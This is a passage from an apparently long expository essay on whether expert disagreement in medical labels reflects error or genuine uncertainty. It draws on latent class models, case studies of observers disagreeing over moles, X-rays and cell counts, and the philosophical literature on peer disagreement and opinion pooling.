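The model resolves most of the anaesthetists' disagreements with near-certainty. In the refit, it left almost no doubt about the class of 40 of the 45 patients. Some of this confidence depends on the method of calculation. Pullin and colleagues' preferred method, which averages over all plausible confusion matrices, gave one of the doubtful patients a 62% probability of belonging to class 2. When they used a single best set of matrices instead, as EM does, the probability rose to 98%. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, also warn that the estimates are probably unstable, because the model has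 63 unknowns in this example and the anaesthetists supplied only 315 ratings.

### Who dissents matters

A vote share gives every observer equal weight, but the error model does not. Walter and Irwig illustrate this with chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers independently looked for thickening of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. They split on 145 of the men. The error model produced these estimates:

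| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds thickening that is absent | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Misses thickening that is present | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |

The estimated share of men with thickening was 5.4%. With these figures, when only one of the three readers reports thickening, the probability calculated in step 3 of the algorithm depends on which reader it is. The probability that the man has thickening is 27% if only reader 1 reports it and 6% if only reader 2 does.

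The votes make reader 2 look like the weakest of the three, but they also fit two other explanations, so Walter and Irwig don't draw that conclusion. Reader 2 may have used a different diagnostic strategy, despite attempts to standardize the definition of an abnormal X-ray. Or readers 1 and 3 may have tended to make the same mistakes, which would make them look accurate and reader 2 look careless.

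### How the label-noise literature classifies disagreement

Machine-learning researchers inherited the assumption that each case has a hidden true class, and their surveys list disagreement between experts as a source of label noise. One example is Frénay and Verleysen's 2014 survey of work from before deep learning, which also classifies noise by what the chance of a wrong label depends on. Noise is "completely at random" if that chance is the same for every case, "at random" if it depends on the true class, and "not at random" if it also depends on the features of the individual case. A confusion matrix describes noise that is "at random", because it gives an observer the same error rates for every case of a given class.

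The 2024 medical review *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* lists a source of noise for each of its 60 studies. For 14 of them, the source is or includes disagreement between experts. Another common entry is "inherent", which means the problem is very hard to label. The review therefore counts the difficulty of a case as noise, even when nobody has shown that a particular label is wrong. It reports estimates of 5% to 40% for variability between observers or within one observer.

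Ju, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Medical Image Classification with Label Noise Using Dual-uncertainty Estimation*, use the term "disagreement label noise". They measure it for each image as

1 − Σ (vote share of each label)²

The score is the probability that two votes drawn at random from the panel's answers, with replacement, will differ. It is 0 for a unanimous panel and 0.42 for a vote of seven to three. The paper adjusts the score for the size of the minority and removes images with high scores from the training data. The formula does not refer to a true class, so the same number could measure how uncertain a case is. The word "noise" comes from the assumption that each image has one correct grade.

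### A probability for each case

The alternative model drops the hidden class. A case with features x has a probability p(x) that a competent observer will choose label A, and each vote is a separate draw with that probability. If k out of m observers choose A, the probability of their particular set of answers is

p(x)ᵏ (1 − p(x))ᵐ⁻ᵏ

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, study a simple version for two labels. They convert a weighted sum t of the features into a probability p, for example with the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A sum of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a sum of 0.85 gives 0.70. When the sum is large, whether positive or negative, the labelers nearly all agree.

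This model also assumes that votes are independent, but only once the case is fixed. Observers can therefore all find the same image confusing without breaking the assumption, which isn't possible in Dawid and Skene's model. Independence is easier to defend if researchers draw a new set of observers at random for each case, because if the same five people read everything, their personal habits affect every panel.

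In the basic version of Cheng and colleagues' model, some observers may be more consistent than others, but all of them lean towards the same label on any given case. The model therefore cannot represent an observer who needs less evidence than colleagues do before diagnosing a disease. Researchers can allow for this by giving each observer a separate probability for each case, but they then have many more numbers to estimate.

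### Ten observers, split seven to three

Suppose ten observers look at a mole, and seven call it melanoma while three call it benign. To apply the error model, assume that each observer is wrong 20% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the mole is equally likely to be melanoma or benign before anyone votes.

If the mole is a melanoma, seven observers were right and three were wrong. The probability of those ten votes is 0.8⁷ × 0.2³. If the mole is benign, the probability is 0.2⁷ × 0.8³. The odds in favor of melanoma are the ratio of the two:

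(0.8⁷ × 0.2³) / (0.2⁷ × 0.8³) = (0.8/0.2)⁴ = 4⁴ = 256 to 1

The probability of melanoma is 256/257, or 99.6%.

In the alternative model, the natural estimate of p(x) is the vote share, 0.7. With ten votes, this estimate is imprecise, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.89.

The 99.6% is the probability that the mole's true class is melanoma, provided that it has a true class and that the assumptions about errors hold. The 0.7 is an estimate of how often further observers would call it melanoma. A doctor therefore can't read the likely result of a biopsy directly from the 0.7, and the 99.6% isn't the chance that a patient's second doctor will agree with the first.

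The 99.6% is also sensitive to the assumptions:

| Error rate | Share of melanomas before the vote | Probability of melanoma after a 7–3 vote |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 99.6% |
| 30% | 50% | 96.7% |
| 40% | 50% | 83.5% |
| 20% | 1% | 72.1% |

In the error model, the odds depend on the difference between the two vote counts, which is four here, and not on the vote share. If 100 observers split 52 to 48, the difference is again four, so the probability is again 99.6%, although the panel is almost evenly divided. Such a result would be good reason to doubt the model, because observers with a 20% error rate would produce a split that close less than once in a billion panels.

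### What votes can reveal

A large set of panels can show whether the error rate is the same for every case, but a single panel can't. If observers are wrong 20% of the time on every case, two of them disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases.

Suppose instead that 36% of cases are clear, and everyone gives them the same label. The other 64% are even-odds cases, where each observer is equally likely to choose either label. Two observers never disagree about a clear case and disagree about half of the others, so the overall disagreement rate is again 0.64 × 0.5 = 32%. If the two labels are equally common, Cohen's kappa is 0.36 in both situations.

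Ten-person panels would give very different results:

| Split | Constant 20% error | Mixture of clear and even-odds cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 10.7% | 36.1% |
| 9–1 | 26.8% | 1.3% |
| 8–2 | 30.2% | 5.6% |
| 7–3 | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| 6–4 | 9.4% | 26.3% |
| 5–5 | 2.6% | 15.8% |

With a constant error rate, most panels have one, two or three dissenters. With the mixture, more than a third are unanimous and about one in six is evenly divided. A few hundred panels are easily enough to tell these patterns apart. Two observers per case are not enough, however many cases they read, because their disagreement rate is the same under both models. This limitation applies to nearly all of HealthBench.

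An eleventh observer would provide another test of the two models. After a vote of seven to three, the constant-error model gives an 80% chance that the next observer will side with the majority. In the mixture model, only an even-odds case can produce a seven-to-three vote, so the chance is 50%. The vote share of 70% would be the wrong forecast under both models. A panel's vote share is only a sample, and the best forecast of the next vote depends on how observers voted on the other cases in the dataset.

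Constant error rates do not fit real votes well. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) fitted Dawid and Skene's model to the votes of five dentists who checked roughly 4,000 X-rays for tooth decay. Votes simulated from the fitted model included more panels with a middling number of positive votes than the real data did. The mixture in the table departs from a constant error rate in the opposite direction, by producing more even splits, but both patterns show that a single set of error rates per observer can be too simple.

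Han and colleagues improved the fit by giving each X-ray a difficulty. In the simplest of their successful versions, the probability that observer j classifies case i correctly is

1 / (1 + e^−(αⱼ − βᵢ))

where αⱼ is the observer's ability and βᵢ is the difficulty of the case. Each observer has one ability for diseased teeth and another for healthy ones. With an ability of 1.39, an observer is right 80% of the time when the difficulty is 0, and 50% of the time when it is 1.39. Dawid and Skene's model is the special case in which every difficulty is 0, a relationship that *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015) also derives for its own, more general model.

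The dentists still differed as individuals. In Pullin and colleagues' analysis of the same dataset, four recognized 90% to 99% of healthy teeth but only 41% to 71% of decayed ones. The fifth recognized 91% of the decayed teeth and 69% of the healthy ones. On 789 X-rays, this dentist was the only one to report decay. Under the error model, most of those reports are false alarms, but the fifth dentist may have needed less evidence to diagnose decay. Versions of Han and colleagues' model that gave each dentist the same ability on diseased and healthy teeth fitted much worse, so researchers need to allow for differences between cases and between observers.

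### Why votes cannot decide between the readings

The error view can still hold when a constant error rate does not fit the votes. In Han and colleagues' model, every tooth has a true class, but the chance of a mistake varies from case to case. With this variation, an error model can fit any pattern of votes that the alternative model can produce.

Suppose observers choose label A on a case with probability p. If p is more than one half, we can call A the true class and say that observers are wrong about this case at a rate of 1 − p. If p is less than one half, we can call B the true class, and the error rate is p. If p is exactly one half, either class can be the true one, and the error rate is 50%. Each vote has the same probability as before, so every possible panel result does too. The mixture of clear and even-odds cases becomes a set of cases that all have true classes, with an error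 rate of 0% on the clear cases and 50% on the others, and the table of splits stays the same.

Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. Two models assign the same probability to every possible observation, so no amount of that kind of data can distinguish them. With ten thousand votes per case, we could estimate p(x) almost exactly but still not know whether 1 − p(x) is an error rate. The same model can also be described in terms of either uncertainty or error. Cheng and colleagues draw votes from a probability that depends on the case, yet they call the votes "noisy labels" and the more probable answer the correct one.

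The choice of error rates still has large practical consequences. Suppose we accept the error reading of the mixture, with even odds before the vote. A panel that splits seven to three must have been looking at a case with a 50% error rate, so the odds in favor of the majority label are (0.5/0.5)⁴, or 1 to 1, and the probability that the majority is right is 50%. That probability was 99.6% when we assumed the same error rate for every case, although the vote and the overall rate of disagreement between pairs of observers were the same.

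Votes alone do not determine which label is true. If we swap the true class of every case and replace each 20% error rate with 80%, the predicted votes stay the same. Han and colleagues exclude this possibility by requiring that observers do better than random guessing. The requirement is reasonable on average, but it can fail for particular kinds of case. In their formula, the same observer gives the wrong label 80% of the time when a case has a difficulty of 2.77. At still higher difficulties, nearly everyone agrees on the wrong label, so the votes look just like those for an easy case. The difficult basal cell carcinomas in Cino and colleagues' study may be an example.

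Neural-network versions of the confusion-matrix model have a related weakness. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, point out that infinitely many combinations of confusion matrices and true-class probabilities can fit the same votes perfectly.

### What happens when errors are not independent

Medical statisticians faced this problem decades ago, when they tried to measure the accuracy of diagnostic tests without a gold standard. They use latent class analysis, a family of methods that includes Dawid and Skene's model. These methods treat the disease as an unobserved ("latent") class and use the results of several tests or observers as imperfect evidence of it.

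Walter and Irwig give two reasons to doubt conditional independence in medicine. Some patients are easy to diagnose and others are borderline, especially when the disease varies along a continuum. Clinicians with similar training may also misclassify the same patients in similar ways. In both cases, clinicians' errors will tend to coincide, and the model will treat shared errors as evidence of accuracy.

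In the mixture of clear and even-odds cases, the average error rate on the error reading is 0.64 × 0.5 = 32%. But once we learn that one observer was wrong, we know that the case is an even-odds one, and the chance that the next observer is wrong rises to 50%. Someone who assumed independence and looked only at how often pairs disagree would calculate an error rate of 20%, well below the actual 32%.

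Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, checked the method using the results of three hearing tests on 666 people, for whom a gold standard also existed. They made all their estimates from the three tests alone, then compared them with the gold standard.

| | Latent class estimate | Gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| People with hearing impairment | 54% | 42% |
| Chance of impairment if all three tests are positive | 99.2% | 63.3% |
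| Chance of impairment if all three tests are negative | 0.9% | 23.5% |
| Impaired people each test detects | 84%, 76%, 90% | 66%, 63%, 75% |
| Unimpaired people each test wrongly flags | 13%, 13%, 31% | 40%, 36%, 54% |

The model greatly overestimated the accuracy of all three tests. It assumed conditional independence, under which tests agree more often than chance only because they detect the same disease, so it counted any such agreement as evidence of accuracy. But these tests also agreed for other reasons. The resulting estimates suggested diagnosing impairment whenever at least two tests were positive, a rule that wrongly flagged 42% of unimpaired people and missed 30% of impaired ones.

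Clinicians' errors may be more or less closely related than those of these tests. But the hearing data show how wrong a figure like 99% can be when it comes only from agreement between imperfect sources. The vote share would have been no safer, since it was 100% among people with three positive tests, even further from the true 63%.

The investigators could not have used the three test results to check the model's assumptions. Three yes-or-no answers have eight possible combinations, whose shares must add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: the share of people with the disease, and two error rates for each test. Except in extreme cases, it can therefore match the data whether or not its assumptions are true. The same problem arises with the three readers of the asbestos workers' X-rays.

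A fourth observer makes it possible to test whether the observers' errors are independent, because the data then provide 15 independent numbers for only nine unknowns. If the errors are not independent, statisticians can add terms for the dependence between them. Erosheva and Joutard name two common ways to do this in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*. One is a finite mixture, which divides cases into a few groups, such as easy and hard. The other is a random effect, which places cases on a continuous scale.

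Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, examined whether data can be used to choose between such models. According to an NIH summary of their work, estimates of diagnostic error are sensitive to the assumed connection between tests, but the competing models are nearly impossible to tell apart. Pepe and Janes add that Albert and Dodd got widely varying accuracy estimates when they fitted different models to the same data. Having more observers therefore helps to reject the simplest error model, but not to identify which of the more complicated ones is right.

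### What outside evidence can add

A reference standard can distinguish between explanations that fit the votes equally well. Suppose pathologists examine tissue from 100 moles, each of which split a panel seven to three. If observers have a constant, independent error rate of 20% and the two classes are equally common, the pathologists should confirm the majority diagnosis in 99 or 100 of the moles. If these are even-odds cases, they should confirm it in about 50.

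The check may not need to be large. Albert and Dodd later studied cases where the gold standard is only partly available, and the NIH summary reports that having it for even a small percentage of cases was enough to make the estimates of error insensitive to the assumed connection between tests. The choice of cases still matters, because doctors mostly biopsy what already looks suspicious, and investigators would learn little from those cases about lesions that every observer missed.

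A result near 50 would show that the majority label was no guide to the tissue diagnosis, but not whether the observers had made mistakes. The photographs might contain too little information, or they might contain a clue that most dermatologists don't know how to use. Investigators could look for such a clue by testing whether any person or program can predict the tissue result from the same photographs. Success on new patients would show that the photographs contained the evidence and that observers had misread it. Repeated failure would support genuine uncertainty, although someone might still find a clue later.

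Repeated readings and better scans can help too, but neither turns an observer's opinion into an independent standard.

Some labels, such as whether a borderline cell counts as a plasma cell, have no outside standard to check against, but the error model can still produce a probability for each cell's "true" class. Pullin and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they say they aim to estimate the true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". Pepe and Janes object more strongly that the accuracy of a test is not well defined if the disease has no clinical definition. In the journal version of their paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2006), they conclude that investigators must justify their assumptions about how tests are connected, using both a clear clinical definition of the disease and biological knowledge of how the test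 results arise.

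## The argument that a split vote is uncertainty and not error

Votes alone can't show whether a minority answer is a mistake, so the case for uncertainty has to rest on how the votes came about. It has four premises:

1. The observers are competent to make the diagnosis.
2. They saw the same evidence.
3. Nothing available at the time shows which of them is wrong.
4. Better data collection would not remove the split.

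If all four are true, a developer who records one answer as correct and the rest as mistakes is claiming more than anyone knows.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, give an example from outside medicine of labels that hide uncertainty. Machine-learning researchers have long used a dataset that divides mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its labels come from a field guide, and some of the mushrooms were of unknown edibility. The dataset labels these poisonous, which is sensible for someone picking mushrooms. But it doesn't show which ones they were, so a classifier that calls one of them edible is marked wrong even if the mushroom is edible.

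The argument is compatible with some of the clinicians being wrong. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. One calculates in her head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. When they have disagreed in the past, each has been right equally often. Christensen thinks that each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence, although at least one of them has certainly made an arithmetic error. Similarly, when clinicians split on whether a mole is cancerous, some of their answers must be false. But according to the argument, the developer does not know which ones, and a false answer need not come from poor judgment.

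### Are the observers competent?

Even well-qualified experts can give a bad answer on a particular occasion. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* describes psychology experiments showing that experts make "slips", for example when they are mentally overloaded. The builders of early expert systems, by contrast, assumed that in most fields they could find experts who did not.

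Competence also varies from case to case. Borgohain and Mariathas cite older research that found a doctor's performance on one case does not predict performance on the next. In a later study of 6,342 medical students, individual test items accounted for about 80% of the error variance. A developer therefore needs evidence that the observers do well on this kind of case, which their qualifications can't provide.

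Competent observers may differ in accuracy. Suppose there are two possible labels, one observer is right on 95% of cases and another on 90%, and their errors are independent. The better observer alone is right in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases, and the weaker one alone in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. The better observer is right in 9.5 / 14 = 68% of their disagreements. That is a good reason to give this observer's answer more weight, but it would still be wrong in about a third of disagreements. If the weaker observer were right on only 60% of cases, the better one would be right in 93% of their disagreements, and it would be reasonable to treat the weaker observer's answer as a probable mistake when they disagreed.

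A whole panel can also share a bias. *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning* (Starke, De Clercq and Elger, 2021) describes how clinicians in the United States are much more likely to diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients with symptoms of a mood disorder than in white patients with similar symptoms. They more often diagnose the white patients, arguably correctly, with a mood disorder such as major depression. A panel could therefore be unanimous about a Black patient and wrong. If nine of ten psychiatrists shared the bias and voted for schizophrenia, the vote share of 0.9 would preserve the bias, and the one dissenter might be right. Researchers found this pattern by comparing many patients, so a panel reading one case at a time could easily miss it.

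### Did they see the same evidence?

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if neither is better placed to answer a question. Kelly (2006) uses the term for people who are equal in general virtues, such as intelligence and thoroughness, and in their exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments. Two dermatologists may look at the same photograph, but one may have seen hundreds of similar moles and learned what the biopsies showed. That experience is also evidence, and a developer can't equalize it by sending both dermatologists the same file. So the premise that panel members are peers is only approximately true of most panels.

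Observers can also have the same evidence but too little of it. Borgohain and Mariathas found more disagreement in the HealthBench conversations with missing context, even though the physicians judging each case had read the same text. The physicians probably filled in the missing details differently. If so, these splits fit the argument well, because each physician answered reasonably and the text did not settle the question.

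### Could anyone tell who was wrong?

Whether a split vote is uncertainty or error depends on when someone asks. A later biopsy may prove one dermatologist right, but it won't show that the other reasoned badly, just as rain doesn't show that a forecaster was unreasonable to put its chance at 30%. If a developer already has the biopsy result and the label is meant to stand for the disease, the developer should use the result, and the premise is no longer true.

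Whether a split vote can be read as uncertainty also depends on how carefully the case has been reviewed. In the study of retinal photographs, specialists often overlooked a small lesion until they discussed the image with colleagues. Looking at the photograph again showed who was wrong, which their separate votes had not. Developers therefore can't assume that a split is unresolvable just because nobody has tried to resolve it. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical text, lists three possible reasons for low agreement: an annotator may often miss information, choose the wrong value, or simply disagree with the others. In that study, adjudicators reviewed the disputed labels to find out which reason applied.

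### Defects and defended judgments

The fourth premise distinguishes a collection defect from a considered judgment. One way to tell them apart is to show the label to the clinician who gave it. The clinician would withdraw a defective label, and the developer could correct it or repair the process that produced it. These remedies don't apply to a considered judgment, because the clinician would look again and give the same answer for the same reasons.

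*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* describes a probable defect in a label. Researchers were checking heart recordings on which a classifier had been confident but apparently wrong, and found one patient with two heart rhythm disturbances where the original label listed only one. Whoever wrote the label would presumably add the second on seeing the recording again.

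Investigators rarely ask observers to defend their judgments, but Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) interviewed theirs for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that language models had given to invented messages about mental health. They were rating text, not diagnosing patients, but the study gives an example of clinicians defending their judgments. On one five-point scale, which measured how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI system, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a more lenient colleague gave a 4.

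Both psychiatrists could explain their scores. The strict one gave a high score only if the program reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their average scores were 2.1 and 3.8, and the midpoint of about 3 matches neither standard. All three psychiatrists had practiced using the scales together for 90 minutes, so confusion is an unlikely cause. A more precise instruction would probably have removed most of this split, but only by choosing one standard over the other.

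In *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*, readers who labeled radiologists' reports often agreed on "infiltrate", a shadow in the lung, but not on "pneumonia/infection". Doctors usually diagnose pneumonia from a combination of clinical findings and test results, so radiologists often leave the question open in their reports. One reader may count a report of a possible infection as pneumonia and another may not, and each could defend the choice. But the labeling scheme also needs fixing, because it requires readers to judge a diagnosis that the report often can't support. The developer could give the readers the clinical records or drop the label.

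The study suggests fewer, broader labels may improve agreement. This can help, but it doesn't tell anyone more about the patient. Högberg and colleagues describe a similar choice in a project to classify the surface of Mars, where a classifier reached 74% accuracy with 14 types of terrain and 92% with five. The better set of labels depends on whether the people choosing a landing site need the finer distinctions.

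A second opinion may not be enough to show that a label is wrong. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reports that two radiologists checked 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. In 40 of the 47 cases on which they disagreed, one radiologist accepted the disease named in the dataset, while the other saw nothing abnormal or couldn't make out the disease. A developer who had consulted only the radiologist who didn't see the disease might have blamed the software that extracted the label.

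Asking clinicians whether they stand by their labels has limits too. The psychiatrists who overdiagnose schizophrenia might defend every diagnosis, and a pathologist who gives a different answer on a second viewing might retract a reasonable first one. A developer can use the test to learn whether there is something to repair, but not which label is true.

### A hidden fact or no fact

A case can satisfy all four premises for two different reasons. On the epistemic version of the conclusion, the case has a correct diagnosis, but the evidence doesn't settle it. For example, a mole may be cancerous even though its photograph fits both a cancerous and a benign diagnosis. On a stronger version, the category has no sharp boundary, so there may be no further fact that would settle a borderline case.

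Gitau argues for something like the stronger version for plasma cells. He draws on Ludwik Fleck, who wrote in 1935 that scientific facts come from "thought collectives", communities that share standards, instruments and concepts. Gitau writes that when two haematologists disagree about a borderline cell, "neither is simply wrong". Each is applying a slightly different version of a standard that their profession maintains but has never fully written down.

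Suppose two haematologists examine the same 200 bone marrow cells from a patient. They agree that 17 are plasma cells and that 8 more are borderline. One counts two of the borderline cells as plasma cells and gets 19 / 200 = 9.5%. The other counts five and gets 22 / 200 = 11%. Only the second result meets the 10% criterion for myeloma, although the haematologists agree about every clear cell.

Some of the uncertainty about this patient comes from missing evidence. Another 200 cells from the same marrow would give a slightly different count by chance, with a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points near the threshold. Examining 2,000 cells would reduce that to 0.7 points. But if the proportions stayed the same, 80 of those cells would be borderline, and the haematologists would still get 9.5% and 11%. An exact threshold can't settle their disagreement if the type of cell being counted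 has no exact boundary.

Other diagnoses may have the same problem. According to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, doctors once classified patients as having or not having sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but now think of them as being on a spectrum.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know, so a borderline case still has a correct answer. On this view, there is an exact point at which a cell stops being a plasma cell, and it depends on how people use the term. A slight change in usage would have moved that point without anyone noticing, so even a correct answer near the boundary would be luck and not knowledge.

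If Williamson is right, one of the two haematologists is wrong about at least some of the cells. The main argument still holds, because neither they nor the developer can know which one is wrong. But the dispute affects what a number such as 0.6 could mean. It could be the probability that the cell lies on one side of a hidden boundary, if such a boundary exists. If there is no fact about how to classify the cell, the number can only describe how haematologists apply the word.

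The stronger version also has narrower implications than it may seem to. Even if there is no fact about how to classify a borderline cell, there can be a fact about whether the patient's disease will progress. Vagueness also doesn't make both labels correct. Christensen similarly argues that two beliefs aren't equally rational just because it is vague which is more rational. Gitau's broader claim, that a correct diagnosis is one that fits a professional standard, is harder to accept, because a profession can share a harmful standard, as it did with schizophrenia.

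Högberg and colleagues argue that people construct every set of reference labels through choices about sources, categories and equipment. They criticize treating an expert as an oracle who is always right or a sensor that records neutrally, since medical experts contradict each other and themselves. They recommend that developers build several sets of labels for the same task and compare the results. However, one of their examples shows that a constructed label can still be false. In a catalog of craters on Mars, a crater was labeled fresh only if there were images from before and after it formed, so some fresh craters were probably labeled as not fresh.

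Other authors in 2026 still treat disagreement mainly as noise. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists variation between observers as a source of "label corruption", although it accepts that cancer diagnoses often rest on interpretation. Even Deslandes and colleagues suggest majority voting or a weighted consensus to reduce noise in endometriosis labels.

### What equally able observers should believe

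Philosophers have spent two decades on the closely related question of how far you should change your mind when you learn that someone just as able as you has studied the same evidence and reached a different conclusion.

Christensen describes two doctors who have examined the same patient and read the same literature. One doctor gives a 65% probability to the simpler of two theories about the symptoms and 35% to the other, which fits the data slightly better. The second doctor does the reverse. Suppose the first doctor's favored theory calls for an extremely painful treatment. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for that doctor to give the treatment while admitting that the colleague's probabilities are equally well supported. The doctor must either conclude that the colleague has weighed the evidence badly or move towards the colleague's view. Christensen favors moving unless the doctor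 has an independent reason to think that the colleague is the one who made a mistake.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, which gives a peer's conclusion as much weight as one's own. He argues that the alternative is absurd, because if you favored your own answer in every dispute, you could tally your peer's supposed mistakes and conclude that you were the better judge without checking any answers. Developers can make the same mistake by scoring a panel against one senior clinician's answers. That clinician will be scored as right every time and every colleague will look worse, even if nobody has consulted a biopsy.

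Elga admits that equal weight seems to have unwelcome consequences. People might have to suspend judgment on almost every controversial question, and someone with 99 peers would have to give their own careful thinking one hundredth of the total weight. But these consequences affect people who already have an opinion, and a developer usually has no diagnosis of their own to give up.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view. He accepts that if two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, neither reading deserves more trust. But people have reasons for their judgments, and some reasons are better than others. On his "total evidence" view, we should weigh the original evidence as well as the fact that peers disagree about it. A dissenter who can point to a lesion on the photograph may therefore deserve more than one vote. A vote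 share counts observers' answers without weighing their reasons, as if they were thermometers. A developer may have to do this if the dataset contains only the answers.

The debate is still open. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin (2025) defends the view that peers who disagree should move towards each other's opinions, after years of criticism that included one writer's "obituary" for the view.

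Part of the dispute is about whether the same evidence can support more than one rational verdict. The uniqueness thesis is that for any body of evidence and any claim, exactly one level of confidence is rational. Kelly thinks this is too strict. If one person is 70% confident and another slightly less so, he sees no reason why both can't be reasonable. Christensen assumes uniqueness for most of his argument, but notes that the one rational response could be a range of probabilities, such as 35% to 65% for a difficult case.

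These positions suggest different things to record:

| Position | What to record |
|---|---|
| Peers deserve equal weight | One probability, with equal influence for equally able observers |
| Reasons matter as well as opinions | Each answer and the reason for it, with more weight for better reasons |
| Evidence permits several rational verdicts | Each observer's probability, or the range |
| The category has no sharp edge | The vote share, as a description of how observers use the term |

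None of them favors recording only the majority answer. A doctor might have a better reason to pick one answer, because patients need treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor whose colleagues are divided between surgery and medication and agree that it is a close call. She should probably suspend judgment about which is better, but she still has to act. A developer labeling an old case doesn't have to choose a treatment and can leave the question open.

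Some disagreements are about what to do rather than what is true. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers close monitoring without drugs. Clinical guidelines don't settle the choice. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma argue that such disagreements don't always have to be resolved in favor of one side, because both may be partly right. When a label names a treatment or a level of urgency, observers who agree on the diagnosis can still split because they weigh the risks differently, and their vote share then partly reflects their values.

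### Averaging is one rule among several

If one person gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.1, the equal weight view, as Kelly describes it, is that both people should move to the average, 0.3. He points out that the view works properly only with degrees of belief. If two of three peers believe something and the third disbelieves it, having all three adopt the majority's belief gives the dissenter too little weight, while having all three suspend judgment gives the dissenter as much weight as the other two together. A hard label has the same limitation because it can't express a degree of belief.

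Statisticians have other ways to combine probabilities, and most are easier to describe using odds, p / (1 − p). Geometric pooling takes the square root of the product of two observers' odds. Another method multiplies the odds, which is correct if the observers started from even odds and then saw independent evidence.

| Two opinions | Average | Geometric pooling | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
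| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The last row shows why the source of the opinions matters. If one doctor has seen a scan and another a blood test, and each independently estimates 0.9, the two results together justify more confidence than either alone. If both have read the same X-ray, the second opinion adds little except reassurance that the first doctor didn't make a mistake, so a figure only slightly above 0.9 makes more sense.

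Averaging also gives different results depending on whether observers account for new evidence before or after they combine their probabilities. Suppose the two observers in the first row learn of a test result that multiplies the odds of disease by nine. If each takes it into account separately, their probabilities become 0.9 and 0.5, and the average is 0.70. If they average first and then apply the test result, they get 0.79. Geometric pooling gives 0.75 in either order. However, a single probability of 0 makes the geometric result 0 regardless of the other observers' probabilities, so the method is unsuitable for yes-or-no votes.

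A vote share averages votes, not the observers' probabilities. Christensen imagines two weather forecasters who put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%. If they could answer only yes or no, and each chose the more likely outcome, they would split evenly even though their estimates are close. Two others at 55% and 95% would both say yes, though their estimates differ much more. Developers can avoid losing this information by asking observers for probabilities.

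Averaging probabilities would still not guarantee that the result was the probability of disease. Elga defines complete deference to an adviser with a simple equation:

P(H | the adviser's probability for H is x) = x

A developer who reads a vote share as the chance of disease is treating the panel as this kind of adviser. For this reading to be right, 60% of the moles with a vote share of 0.6 for melanoma, for example, would have to be melanomas. That could be true for some panels, but the developer has to check it against biopsies or follow-up. Elga thinks such complete deference is rarely justified, even towards a single expert.

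### The objection that variability is a flaw

In their book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that unwanted variation in professional judgment is a flaw that organizations should reduce. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) applies their ideas to medicine. Bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter of errors around that average. In the book's terms, level noise arises because some doctors are generally stricter than others. Pattern noise arises when doctors react differently to particular kinds of case, and it includes occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue or hunger.

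Dlugos and colleagues give the example of two men who visit the same clinic with the same kind of chest pain. One is told he has strained a muscle, and the other is referred for an X-ray of his heart's arteries. In one of the 14 studies they review, surgeons judged 19 test cases twice. Only five cases drew agreement from more than 90% of the surgeons. In 12 of the 19, at least a fifth of the answers changed the second time.

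It is tempting to think that such differences cancel out across many patients. But suppose a patient's true risk is 20%, and three doctors estimate it at 10%, 20% and 30%. The average is exactly right, but two of the three doctors are wrong, and the patient may see only one of them. For numerical estimates, statisticians express this as

average squared error = bias² + variance

Here the bias is zero, and all the error comes from the variance.

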